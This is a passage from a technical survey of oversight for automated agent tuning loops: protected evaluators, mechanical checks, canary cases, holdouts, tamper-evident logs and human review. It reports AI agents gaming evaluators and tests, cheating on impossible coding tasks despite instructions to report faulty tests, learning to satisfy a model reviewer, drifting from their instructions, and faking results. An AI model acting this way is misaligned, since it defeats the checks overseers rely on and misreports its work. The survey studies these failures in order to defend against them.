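The critic, the optimiser and the teacher are language models without tools, so they can't open files, run code or start other agents. Their only input is the text the orchestrator sends them. Wahi separated the critic from the optimiser because a model that does both jobs can invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it has already chosen. The teacher is about as capable as the other two and differs only in authority.

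The orchestrator is an exception to the principle, because it both measures results and applies changes. Wahi does this to put every consequential action in one place, where code can check it. This protects the evaluator only if fixed rules, rather than a model's judgment, control what the orchestrator does. *L3M* (2026), a framework for agents that modify themselves, divides power further by letting no party both write and run a program. Each approval specifies the exact bytes approved, so nobody can alter the program afterwards.

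The three subagents start each iteration without memory. Lessons from earlier iterations are in the prompt and the orchestrator's scorecard, which people can read, so an untested belief can't persist in an agent's private conversation. But the inputs that Wahi lists for the critic and the optimiser do not include previously rejected changes, so these two agents may propose one again.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, give another reason for starting agents afresh. They ran CORAL, a system whose agents resume the same conversation after every restart, on a task of speeding up code for a graphics processor. The last improvement came after 231 million of the run's 1 billion tokens. The agents then kept declaring their solutions optimal, and they made no tool calls in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions. In the researchers' own system, a program stores the candidates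 and results and gives each new agent only what it needs. On a similar task, its final programs averaged 1,112 processor cycles over three runs, compared with 1,276 for the best competing system.

The systems in that comparison differ in many ways, and the researchers' ablations kept every agent stateless, so the benefit of restarting remains unmeasured. They did test the benefit of limiting what agents read. When each worker could see the full record and the other workers' candidates, the one full-length run ended at 1,336 cycles. Zhang and colleagues also note that stored candidates may contain code that exploits the evaluator, so a system with stateless agents still needs a protected evaluator.

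### One change through the acceptance rule

Let *S* be the current prompt, *p* a proposed change and *S* ⊕ *p* the prompt with that change. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, and *T*(*p*) is 1 if the teacher accepts it. *R* is the share of training cases that pass. The orchestrator applies the change only if

*M*(*p*) = 1 and *T*(*p*) = 1,

and keeps it only if

*R*(*S* ⊕ *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*).

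Suppose a prompt for reviewing contracts passes 60 of 80 training cases, and several of the failures involve contracts that run for too long. A change would go through these steps:

1. The critic reads the failed cases and concludes that the prompt never states the legal limit on a contract's length.
2. The optimiser drafts a change with one new instruction and one example.
3. The orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. The change may add at most one example and edit at most two instructions, or five if the critic has asked for a restructuring. It may not tell the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services. The new prompt must also parse correctly and keep the same output format.
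4. The teacher judges whether the new rule would hold for other contracts, fits the prompt's structure, is concise and can be carried out. It rejects text that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case.
5. The orchestrator applies the change and reruns the training cases. If 63 pass, it keeps the change. If only 58 pass, the critic diagnoses the new failures and the optimiser tries to repair the change.

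If the mechanical checks or the teacher reject the optimiser's draft, the optimiser can revise it. It gets up to three attempts for each kind of failure before the orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

The rule keeps a change that leaves the pass rate unchanged, so useless instructions can accumulate. It also compares only totals, so a change that fixes three cases and breaks three others passes. *AskALCF* (2026), a support assistant for supercomputer users, has a stricter rule that a change must improve the cases it targets and leave a separate set of control cases stable.

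### Why a mechanical rejection overrides the teacher

A mechanical check can only reject changes, so a badly written one may block a good change but can't cause a bad one to be accepted. The teacher can make both errors, and it reads text that another model has written to get its approval. If the teacher could overrule the checks, the optimiser could get a bad change accepted just by writing text that the teacher approves.

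The rule ends with a measurement because the teacher's approval is not reliable enough on its own. In six cases, the teacher approved a change that had also passed the mechanical checks, but the pass rate then fell, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Wahi also argues that better instructions would not make a model's verdict reliable enough. In a separate experiment, Wahi had a language model judge the quality of 54 code repositories and compared its scores with reference scores. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric never raised exact agreement above its starting level of 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This is weak evidence that structuring the judge's output works better than refining its instructions, because the final result matched the reference scores on only three more repositories than the starting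 one, and another model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores.

Running the mechanical checks before the evaluation also saves money, because a mechanical check costs almost nothing compared with an evaluation. In one run with 100 cases, the evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while the critic, optimiser and teacher used about 15,000 in total.

### The five layers

Wahi groups PROCTOR's protections into five layers.

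| Layer | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution, without file tools or saved results | The tested agent copies stored answers | Exploits that need no files, such as repeating a judge's favourite keywords |
| Subagents without tools or lasting memory | The optimiser explores the test environment, or old beliefs steer its proposals | The optimiser learns the teacher's preferences during retries |
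| Mechanical checks | A change breaks the output format, adds too much or tells the agent to use tools | Harmful wording that no rule covers |
| Frozen test cases | Overfitting to the training cases goes unnoticed | Small losses, and labelling errors that affect both sets |
| Canary cases | A leak of the answers goes unnoticed | Exploits that don't use the leaked answers, or that use them selectively |

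#### Frozen test cases

The orchestrator splits the cases once, at the start, and never shows the test cases to the subagents. After each iteration, it reads only the overall test pass rate. If the training pass rate has risen and the test pass rate has not, it records a warning. The warning does not block the change, because the acceptance rule uses only the training cases.

Most of Wahi's suites were too small for a separate test set, which PROCTOR creates only when there are at least 20 cases. On the largest suite, with 81 training and 19 test cases, tuning raised the training pass rate by 11.1 percentage points and the test pass rate by 10.5. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation. But the support is weak, because 10.5 points is two test cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

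#### Canary cases

A canary case has a reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi got the idea from the badly written contract case that had exposed the copied answers. If an agent passes a canary, or scores 100% on a suite that contains one, the orchestrator stops accepting changes until an audit for leaks is complete. A canary can reveal a leak that the engineer did not anticipate.

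Passing a canary is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the agent cheated. Wahi notes elsewhere that coincidence, an ambiguous case or a fault in the evaluator could also cause a pass. Engineers should therefore measure how often canaries miss leaks and how often they raise false alarms, and report both rates separately from accuracy. They should also keep canaries out of the training score. Otherwise the critic would treat a failed canary as an error to fix, and the loop would start tuning the prompt towards a wrong answer.

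*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes a related canary, a unique piece of text placed where the agent should never look. If the text appears in the agent's output, the agent has reached a protected part of the system and its score is unreliable.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses impossible programming tasks to measure how often agents cheat. The tests contradict the written task, and the agents are told to follow the task, so they can pass only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks, although its instructions told it to stop and report a faulty test. A single canary in a tuning loop can reveal a leak, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often an agent cheats.

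### What the rejections show

PROCTOR's checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals in roughly 50 iterations.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

These numbers are little evidence of the value of the more elaborate layers. Karpathy's loop would also have reversed the six changes that lowered the pass rate. The two changes with too many examples resulted from a mistake in PROCTOR itself, whose written instructions allowed three examples per change while the mechanical check allowed one. The deleted rubric and the impossible case date from early versions, before all the protections were in place. Only the other three rejections, all for instructions to use tools, clearly show the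 finished system's extra checks working. Wahi did not run the loop without the checks for comparison, and harmful changes that passed all of them can't be counted from the log.

Wahi also admits that the retry loop can reproduce the problem PROCTOR was meant to solve. The optimiser normally restarts without memory, but it keeps its conversation during retries so it can respond to the teacher's objections. By the third attempt, the optimiser may have improved the change, or it may just have learned what this teacher accepts.

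Retries would weaken the teacher's check even if the optimiser learned nothing. If the teacher wrongly accepts a bad draft 20% of the time, and its decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of three bad drafts passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk but does not remove it. A second teacher, whose objections the optimiser never sees, could check the final draft.

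### An evaluator that alone records outcomes

PROCTOR needs a teacher partly because nobody can compute whether an instruction generalises. The design can be simpler when a program can measure everything that matters. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system in which agents write the training code and only an external evaluator records the outcome.

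Each agent specialises in one part of the code, such as the network's structure or the training data. It reads the record of earlier trials, edits the code and submits it with a hypothesis. The evaluator runs the code and assigns a score and one of nine status labels. The labels distinguish, for example, a valid run without improvement from a crash, an oversized file or a run that took too long. The loop keeps a change only if the run was valid and beat the best score so far.

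The result has to come from a program separate from the training code. When the task was to train an image classifier as fast as possible, a script outside the training code measured the time, and a run counted only if accuracy averaged at least 96% over ten seeds. In a language-model task, a protected program extracted the score from the training log.

The three main runs contained 1,197 trials, of which 45 improved the score and 592 were valid without improving it. The other 560 failed, often by breaking a limit. The exact failure labels let later agents build on some of these trials. For example, one change to a small language model improved its score but made the submission 2,056 bytes too large. A later agent kept the idea, saved the space elsewhere and produced a valid improvement.

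This record may help agents considerably. Over 200 trials, agents that could read it found 16 improvements, while agents in a control run that saw only the current best code and its score found 3. The control agents exceeded the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for the others. Each setup was run only once, but the gap is large. Agents can therefore receive detailed feedback from an evaluator that is kept out of their reach.

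Ning and colleagues found no edits to the evaluator in the two tasks whose logs recorded every edited file. They did not run the system without protecting the evaluator, so it is unclear whether the agents would have tampered with an unprotected one. Even with a protected evaluator, a result can pass by luck. The fastest image classifier averaged 96.008% accuracy, just above the required 96%, so another ten seeds might have put it below.

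### Protected scores that measure the wrong thing

These protections don't make the score a better description of the task. PROCTOR would protect wrong labels as well as right ones, and a loop with a reliable evaluator may optimize a bad objective faster. Ning and colleagues mention this risk and recommend stronger human review and an audit of the objective in sensitive fields. Wahi lists three of the eleven recorded types of evaluation failure as having no mechanical remedy, including a judge that rates a trivial defect as worse than a serious one. For goals such as real sign-ups, the evaluator also has to measure something outside the loop.

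Agents can help find errors in the evaluator without having the power to correct them. In the recitation study, both Claude Code and Codex reported the same training label as probably wrong and declined to fit it. A human then checked and corrected the label. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and ask for human help when a task seemed faulty. On one set of impossible tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

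### Rules that miss the meaning of a change

A program that checks only the text of a change can't distinguish a general principle from a memorised answer, because both can have the same wording. Suppose a change tells the agent to reject contracts longer than 24 months. The rule should hold for new contracts if that limit comes from a published standard, but it may be useless for them if the optimiser chose 24 because three failed training cases happened to exceed it.

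PROCTOR leaves this decision to the teacher, which checks whether the rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. The teacher may also be unable to tell where a number came from. If the optimiser had to name the standard behind each new limit, a person could check that claim.

### What isolation costs

Removing tools can make honest work fail. Four cases timed out in Wahi's baseline without file tools. A new instruction not to use the tools, placed below the old instruction to read a file, fixed two of them. Moving it above the old instruction and stating that it took priority fixed the other two.

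When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files from coding agents, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, though some other shortcuts remained. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

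*Scientist World* (2026) combines open and hidden evaluation. The agent can run a read-only evaluator while it works, and the system creates the hidden one only after freezing the agent's method. If the final test fails, the agent gets five turns to repair the surrounding software, such as a missing package. If the test still fails, the agent gets three more turns, flagged in the log, in which it may edit the method itself. The hidden data and the scoring program stay protected throughout.

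Separating the roles does not always make a loop more expensive. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided a loop into directing the search, proposing candidates and judging them. The private evaluator returns only a candidate's validity, score and summary metrics. Token costs were about 64% lower than with four CORAL agents, which direct the search and write the candidates. Extending the agents' autonomy to judging inflated the score.

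## Holdout data, acceptance rules and the record of trials

To judge a finished search, an outsider needs a test on data that the search never used and a complete record of the trials. A protected evaluator ensures that a score is genuine, but the test is needed to check whether the winning configuration also does well on new cases. The record shows how many other configurations the agent tried, which the outsider can't tell from the score.

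### Shin's protocol

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapts Karpathy's loop for economic research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and adds a holdout test after the search.

The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro area growth into one. A simple average is hard to beat, because estimating a separate weight for each forecaster from a few dozen past quarters adds error. In 2019, Diebold and Shin proposed peLASSO, a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. Two settings control how strongly it does this. With the settings that were best in hindsight, its typical error was 1.400 percentage points, compared with 1.504 for the simple average. The 2019 study gave no rule for choosing the settings from past data alone, so Shin told the agent to find one.

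The protocol uses four files:

- The instruction contract, program.md, states the goal and the rules in ordinary English.
- The editable script, train.R, turns the forecasts available at a given date into one combined forecast. The agent may edit only this file.
- The evaluator, prepare.R, gives the script only past data and calculates its root-mean-square error over 65 quarters from 2000 to 2016.
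- The log, results.tsv, has one row per trial with the code version, the score, a one-line description and a status of "keep", "discard" or "crash".

The search starts from the simple average and follows the same cycle as Karpathy's loop, keeping a new version of the script only if the error falls. The agent logs each result before deciding whether to keep the new version, so that an interruption can't erase the result. Once the agent has used its budget of about 200 trials, the researcher scores the final script once on the holdout.

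Claude Code with Opus 4.6 ran three independent searches totaling 661 trials. It kept 149 changes and discarded 504, and eight trials crashed. Shin assembled the holdout, the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches ended, so the agent's workspace never contained it.

The table gives each method's error divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 | *p*-value, full holdout |
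|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (232 trials) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 | 0.177 |
| Run 2 (228 trials) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.127 |
| Run 3 (201 trials) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 | 0.852 |
| Average of up to six forecasters, from the 2019 study | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.240 |

The search data overstated the gain in every run. On the holdout data, Run 1's improvement shrank from 14% to about 6% and Run 2's from 49% to 19%, while Run 3 went from 19% better than the simple average to 9% worse.

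### What the significance tests allow

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the method were truly no more accurate than the simple average. None of the *p*-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Shin warns that the tests have little power, because there are only 36 quarters and the errors in neighbouring quarters are related. The holdout therefore can't establish whether Runs 1 and 2 beat the simple average.

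The pandemic also dominates the full holdout. Based on the reported errors, the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error. Runs 1 and 2 also lead without those quarters, which is reassuring, but the *p*-values remain above 0.1.

The evidence against Run 3 is weak too. Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current downloads, which changed the growth figures for the search period by an average of 0.08 percentage points. Run 3's ratio on the holdout fell from 1.089 to 0.962, while those of Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed. These small revisions moved Run 3's method from worse than average to better than average, so it is fragile but not necessarily bad.

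Shin also scored six intermediate versions of the agent's methods on the same holdout. These scores help explain the results, but anyone who now picks the best of the nine by holdout score is selecting on that data again.

### Drift from the instructions

The agent's contract included the instruction "Do not try to combine with other methods." It also included advice to combine earlier near-misses or try "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. As gains became harder to find, the agent increasingly followed the second instruction over the first. These rows from the Run 3 log show when this happened.

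| Trial | Error | What the agent tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.504 | The simple average |
| 2 | 1.469 | Ordinary cross-validation to choose peLASSO's settings |
| 25 | 1.446 | A separate penalty for each forecaster |
| 113 | 1.320 | An average over several nearly optimal settings |
| 138 | 1.253 | A blend of 80% peLASSO and 20% another method |
| 201 | 1.216 | A revised version of the blend |

Run 3 still stayed closest to the assigned method, while Run 2 abandoned peLASSO altogether. Run 2's final script ranks the forecasters by recent accuracy, takes the median forecast of the best ones and subtracts 80% of the latest known error. This correction accounts for most of the gain, since the holdout ratio is 0.990 without it. Shin attributes the correction's success to biases that persist from one quarter to the next. Adjusting Deming's funnel also helps in that situation.

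The correction requires the previous quarter's actual growth, which the evaluator supplies at every forecast date in both the search and the holdout. If a forecaster working in real time would not yet have that figure, neither test would reveal the problem.

Shin defines drift as a search that follows every rule a program can check but moves away from the kind of solution the researcher had in mind. For example, a program can verify that the agent edited only train.R, but it can't easily verify that the agent did not combine methods, because any working script receives a score. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* lists "implementation drift under pressure" among six recurring failures of research agents.

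Drift from the instructions and overfitting can occur separately. Run 2 strayed furthest from the instructions and did best on the holdout, while Run 3 strayed least and did worst. Overfitting appears as a gap between the search score and the holdout score, but to find drift, someone has to compare the code and the log with the instructions.

Whether Run 2's drift matters depends on the purpose of the search. An institution that only wants better forecasts may welcome the new method. But Shin asked for a way to tune peLASSO, which Run 2 doesn't provide. The variant closest to the original method, an intermediate version from Run 1 that used cross-validation, was 2.7% worse than the simple average on the holdout. The search therefore made little or no progress on its stated task, even though its best scores kept improving.

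Shin's log shows this, but an outsider must take much of the log on trust. The agent wrote it, and the contract required the agent to keep the file out of version control. The public archive contains the logs and the final code but not the full code history. A reader can see a description of each discarded trial but can't rerun the trial or tell whether someone has altered its row in the log.

### Testing a frozen result once

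Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout lets a search use a holdout repeatedly by limiting what each answer reveals about the holdout. Shin's protocol leaves the search unrestricted and tests only its result. This works only if the result can't change in response to the test. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a system that tunes the software around a coding agent to use fewer tokens, therefore fixes its metrics and tolerances before the search and freezes the candidate before the final test. If the candidate fails, the system rejects it and does not resume the search.

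In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested frozen configurations on 36 tasks from three benchmarks. Agents separately searched for better descriptions of the molecules, better models and additional training data. The researchers then retrained each selected configuration and scored it once on the holdout. On one benchmark, an improvement of 4.2% remained on the holdout, compared with 0.6% for a standard automated tuning system with the same number of trials.

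Other validation gains shrank or reversed on the holdout data. One model search improved the validation score by 4.1% but the holdout score by only 0.3%, which is consistent with the model having been selected by luck. In another case, adding data raised the validation score by 2.2% but lowered the holdout score by 1.9%, probably because the new measurements differed from those in the test set. Downloaded data can also contain much of the holdout set. A filter rejected several outside files that included between 64% and 89% of the test molecules.

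*Auto Research for Materials* (2026) scores every frozen alternative on the holdout, not just the winner. This shows whether any of the others performs better than the winner. Switching to a better alternative would require another holdout to confirm it.

A holdout can also give engineers good reason to adopt a result. In the recitation study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, the best agent-written program outperformed the existing production system about tenfold on the holdout and has since replaced it.

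### Zhang's trading loop

Trading research needs stricter checks than most tuning, because prices are noisy and a search through past data easily finds trading rules that would have made money by chance. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes trading rules but trusted code makes every decision about them.

Shin's agent could write any program, whereas Zhang's model can only fill in a form. It chooses a time of day, a condition on earlier price movements and one of two types of options trade. Trusted code interprets the form, so the model can't drift into a different kind of method, but it also can't discover anything the form leaves out. If Shin had offered only a list of peLASSO settings, the agent would never have found Run 2's correction.

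The program rejects duplicates and near-duplicates, such as an old rule with one number changed, before they use up a trial, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct ideas. It also accepts at most two candidates from each family of ideas.

A candidate passes through three periods of data: discovery, validation and holdout. It has to meet every condition at each stage, and a high score on one can't compensate for failure on another. The main conditions are:

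- The rule makes money after trading costs.
- It still makes money when costs are higher than expected.
- The program resamples the trading weeks 2,000 times, and the lower bound on average profit stays above zero.
- The result rests on enough trades and enough weeks.
- In the main version of the system, no year in the validation period shows a loss.

At most three candidates go on to validation. The program fixes the conditions, costs and data periods before the first trial, and any later change starts a new campaign. Before the holdout data is opened, the program writes a permanent receipt. If the test then crashes, the holdout still counts as used.

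Every proposal, refusal, crash and result goes into a tamper-evident log. Each record includes a hash of the record before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one, and the program halts the campaign. Someone who controls the whole file could still alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. An outsider can rule that out only with an earlier hash stored somewhere else. Zhang has published one preregistered plan with its log, but the full campaign records are available only on request.

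### A strategy that failed on the holdout

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Traders usually scale it to one year. A ratio of 1 means the average yearly gain is as large as a typical yearly fluctuation. A ratio that stays near 3 would be exceptional.

In its thirteenth run on one market, the language model proposed selling options on Mondays and Tuesdays that would expire the same day. The options were on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index. The seller receives a payment at the start and loses money if the fund falls far enough by the close. Each trade combines two options with different strike prices, the fixed prices at which their holders may sell shares in the fund. The table gives profit as a percentage of the trade's width, the gap between the two strike prices.

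| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Average profit per trade | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The strategy met every condition in discovery and validation, and eight of nine on the holdout. It remained slightly profitable at double the cost, but it lost money in one half of the holdout period, so the program rejected it. A loop that accepted any validation ratio above 3 would have adopted it.

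The rejected strategy may still have had value. If returns are independent, a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over *T* years has a standard error of roughly 1/√*T*, or 1.4 for half a year. A result of 0.26 is therefore compatible with a true ratio of 2. The error is probably larger for a strategy that collects small payments and occasionally takes a big loss. The holdout does show that the earlier results were too optimistic to trade on.

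Zhang also used the record before opening the holdout. The frozen specification of the strategy had gone missing, so Zhang reconstructed it and confirmed that it reproduced the logged discovery ratio to six decimal places.

### What survived

Across about two dozen campaigns, Zhang reports two results that met their conditions. Stocks with a high share of trading outside public exchanges tended to earn lower returns over the following days, and stocks that fell on days of a general market crash tended to recover afterwards. The second finding is less secure because that campaign had registered the opposite hypothesis, that unusual price moves continue. Zhang presents both as research findings, not as trading strategies.

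Nearly everything else failed. None of the language model's 40 proposals for overnight options passed discovery. Of 232 simple rules for daily trading, four passed discovery and none passed validation. One of 138 hypotheses about bitcoin bets passed formally, but only because it used trading volume from the same period it was meant to predict.

The conditions also missed errors that nobody had foreseen. One overnight trade passed validation with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, although 56% of its profit came from the general rise in the market. The four daily trading rules that passed discovery bought shares after a 20-day fall and also after a 20-day rise. The direction of the earlier move did not matter, because almost any purchase in that period would have made money. After these failures, Zhang added new conditions, including a test that removes the effect of the market's movement.

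### Using the log to correct for the number of trials

A complete log lets a reader calculate how good the best result would look by luck alone. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a trading agent that runs every test through one program, which records it automatically. The program then compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the best ratio expected from luck in that many trials. If the trials' ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, this threshold is about 0.8 after 10 trials and 1.3 after 100. A single hypothesis registered in advance needs almost no such correction.

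Searches with two language models and up to 100 candidates each produced no strategy that passed the full evaluation. The same tests confirmed the returns of simply holding a broad set of investments, so they were not impossible to pass.

The correction does not detect leaked data. Gencay planted a strategy that used future prices, and it passed every statistical test with a Sharpe ratio of 35. Researchers can use the log to correct for a long search, but they can prevent this kind of cheating only by restricting access to the data.

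### Tying each number to its file

An agent's final report may contain hundreds of numbers that the log of trials does not cover. The largest attempt to trace such numbers is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

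In *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the agent that writes the paper links each sentence containing a number to a line of the experiment log. A program then checks that the numbers in the sentence and the log agree within 5%. In 15 papers, it matched 627 of 639 numbers. Most of the other 12 were details such as the memory size of a graphics processor, not experimental results.

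A 5% tolerance is too loose for most tuning. On Karpathy's task, the best method gained less than 2%, so the default score could pass this check in place of the winning one.

A reported number can also be real but come from a different run. Meng and colleagues reran the code behind papers from five research systems. Reported scores matched the rerun in all 12 ScientistOne papers and in 5 to 11 of the 12 papers from each of the other systems. In one paper by an older system, AI Scientist-v2, the submitted program scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39. The higher number was in the agent's files, but it came from another version of the program, which the agent had run to test one component. A useful record therefore links each number to the exact configuration that produced it, as well as to a file.

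An agent can also leave an unfavourable number out of a report. In a simulation system described in the University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, a supervisor guards against this by naming in advance the results that the report must include.

Even a complete set of links does not show that the experiment was sound. In the study of 936 agents, an agent editor read the code of three submissions and found that one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Numbers from that script would match their output files. Maier also reports that agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" in performance. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

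Saved data and code let others test such interpretations. One editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the stored data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that the recorded steps may not be the ones that ran, so an outsider still needs to rerun at least some of them.

### Holdouts that the model may remember

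A language model's training data can include information about the holdout period even when the holdout is kept outside the workspace. Shin's holdout ends in 2025 and Opus 4.6 dates from early 2026, so the model's training data probably covered much of that period. The script received only forecasts and past outcomes, but an agent trained on information about the pandemic could still favor methods that recover quickly from a shock. Shin therefore calls the holdout a guardrail "rather than proof".

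In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured this kind of memory by giving seven modern models only a date and asking whether US growth in that quarter had been above 2%. For comparison, they asked the same questions of models trained only on text from before the event. Some models that could not have known the answers still reached an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, because they had general expectations about different eras. Six of the seven modern models clearly outperformed the main comparison model, which suggests that they remembered some outcomes.

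It is unclear whether this memory improves forecasts. When the modern models read central-bank documents to help predict growth, any advantage was a few percent of the error, too small for a test that could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 13%.

The simplest remedy, according to *Fake Date Tests* (2026), is to test a model on periods after its release. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) warns that these periods may be too short to separate skill from chance. A later model's training data may also cover a period that its predecessor's did not. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) therefore calls for a new check whenever a test period is reused with a different model. It adds that worse performance on periods after a model's training data ends does not prove that the model had memorised earlier ones, because the market may have changed.

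### Spent holdouts, low power and strict rules

Once a researcher uses a holdout result to revise the method, that holdout becomes part of the search. For a trading rule or an economic forecast, replacing it means waiting for new data. Zhang once left a holdout unused because every candidate had already failed validation, so the test could not have changed any decision.

Waiting for enough new data can take many years. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection, distinguishing a strategy from one with no return takes about 7.85/*S*² years of data, where *S* is the true Sharpe ratio. That is about ten months for a ratio of 3, eight years for a ratio of 1 and 31 years for a ratio of 0.5. Gencay similarly concludes that confirming a moderate advantage takes decades of new data, unless the strategy can be tested on many markets at once.

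Requiring a candidate to meet several conditions makes false acceptances rarer but also rejects some real gains. If a good strategy has a 90% chance of meeting each of nine independent conditions, it meets all nine only 39% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because a strategy that meets one condition is more likely to meet the others.

Zhang gives an example of such a loss. Selling same-day options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, earned a premium that Zhang considers real and mostly independent of the market's direction. The best version met every condition but one, which it missed by about 0.01% of the trade's width. A planned repeat on QQQ failed the same condition by a similar amount. In both markets, the worst weeks came from the same few sudden shocks. Zhang kept the threshold unchanged because moving it after seeing the results would have made the rule part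 of the search.

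## Human review, limits on changes and rollback

Zhang's program rejected trading strategies without human approval, but Zhang had chosen the conditions it applied. Even in a highly automated loop, people have four tasks, each requiring different evidence.

| Task | Question for the reviewer | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the score and constraints | What could get worse while the score improves? | Raw measurements of everything that matters to users, and examples of outputs with high and low scores |
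| Approving a risky change | What will this do to the running system, and can we reverse it? | The exact command or values, the current and original values, and failed trials of similar changes |
| Redirecting a stalled search | Has the idea run out, or is something broken? | All trials, including failures, with their training curves, and a new run of the unchanged baseline |
| Judging the final result | Is the gain real and worth the added complexity? | Holdout scores and repeated runs for the baseline and the winner, every difference between them, and the number of trials |

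The agent's summary can help a reviewer find the relevant records, but it will leave out any fault that the agent has not noticed.

Database tuning shows why a person should set constraints before an agent starts its search. *AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tunes the MySQL and PostgreSQL databases. The agent can change how often MySQL forces its transaction log onto the disk. Doing this less often raises throughput, but a power failure can then erase about the last second of completed transactions. A throughput score doesn't reflect that risk, so someone has to decide in advance whether to accept it.

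### A fault that the agent never reported

An engineer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly left an agent running Karpathy's loop overnight on a rented GPU. In 40 experiments, the agent kept 9 changes and discarded 28, and 3 runs crashed. Validation loss improved by 5.9%, and peak memory use fell from 44 to 17 gigabytes. Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, and the engineer then started reading the logs.

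A linter, a program that automatically checks and tidies code, changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved train.py. The agent looked only at the differences recorded in Git, which showed the value it had chosen. The runs finished normally with plausible scores, so the agent kept proposing ideas and never reported a problem. The engineer estimated the lost time at roughly four hours. Forty runs of five minutes each take only 3 hours 20 minutes, so the estimate must include time between runs.

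The account does not prove that the linter caused the plateau, since the agent may also have run out of easy improvements. But if the incumbent's score dated from before the linter's first edit, every later candidate was compared with a score obtained at a different learning rate. Rerunning the incumbent would have exposed the problem only if the edit changed the score by more than the noise, while printing the learning rate from the running program would have exposed it regardless. The engineer plans to add a three-line file check before each experiment. In AgenticDB, a program similarly confirms that new values have taken effect after a configuration is applied.

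The same engineer had also asked agents to repair 15 sets of reusable instructions for Claude Code. The agents rewrote 13 of them, and manual review found that three had become worse in subtle ways. In one, the agent had deleted a question to the user because nobody had documented its purpose. In another, the new description was so precise that it no longer matched the vague, misspelled requests of real users. The engineer knew how people used the instructions, which the files did not record, and so could catch these errors.

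### Understanding before gains

Google advises engineers to spend most of a tuning project learning how the system behaves and comparatively little of it trying to lower validation error. An engineer who knows which settings matter and which interact can remove changes that entered the configuration by accident.

The best learning rate usually depends on a network's structure, so a fair comparison of networks with different numbers of layers requires tuning the learning rate separately for each. A loop that adds a layer, keeps the old learning rate and runs once may reject a better network.

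Google also recommends looking at the training curves of at least the best few trials. A curve that is still falling at the end suggests that longer training would help, while a validation error that starts rising indicates overfitting. If the best values lie at the edge of the permitted range, the range may be too narrow. If many trials crash, the code may contain a bug. These checks are useful to a person deciding how to redirect a stalled search, but they use trials that could have gone toward finding a better score. Google offers them as practical advice, without an experiment comparing this use of trials with searching only for a better score.

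### Approval fatigue

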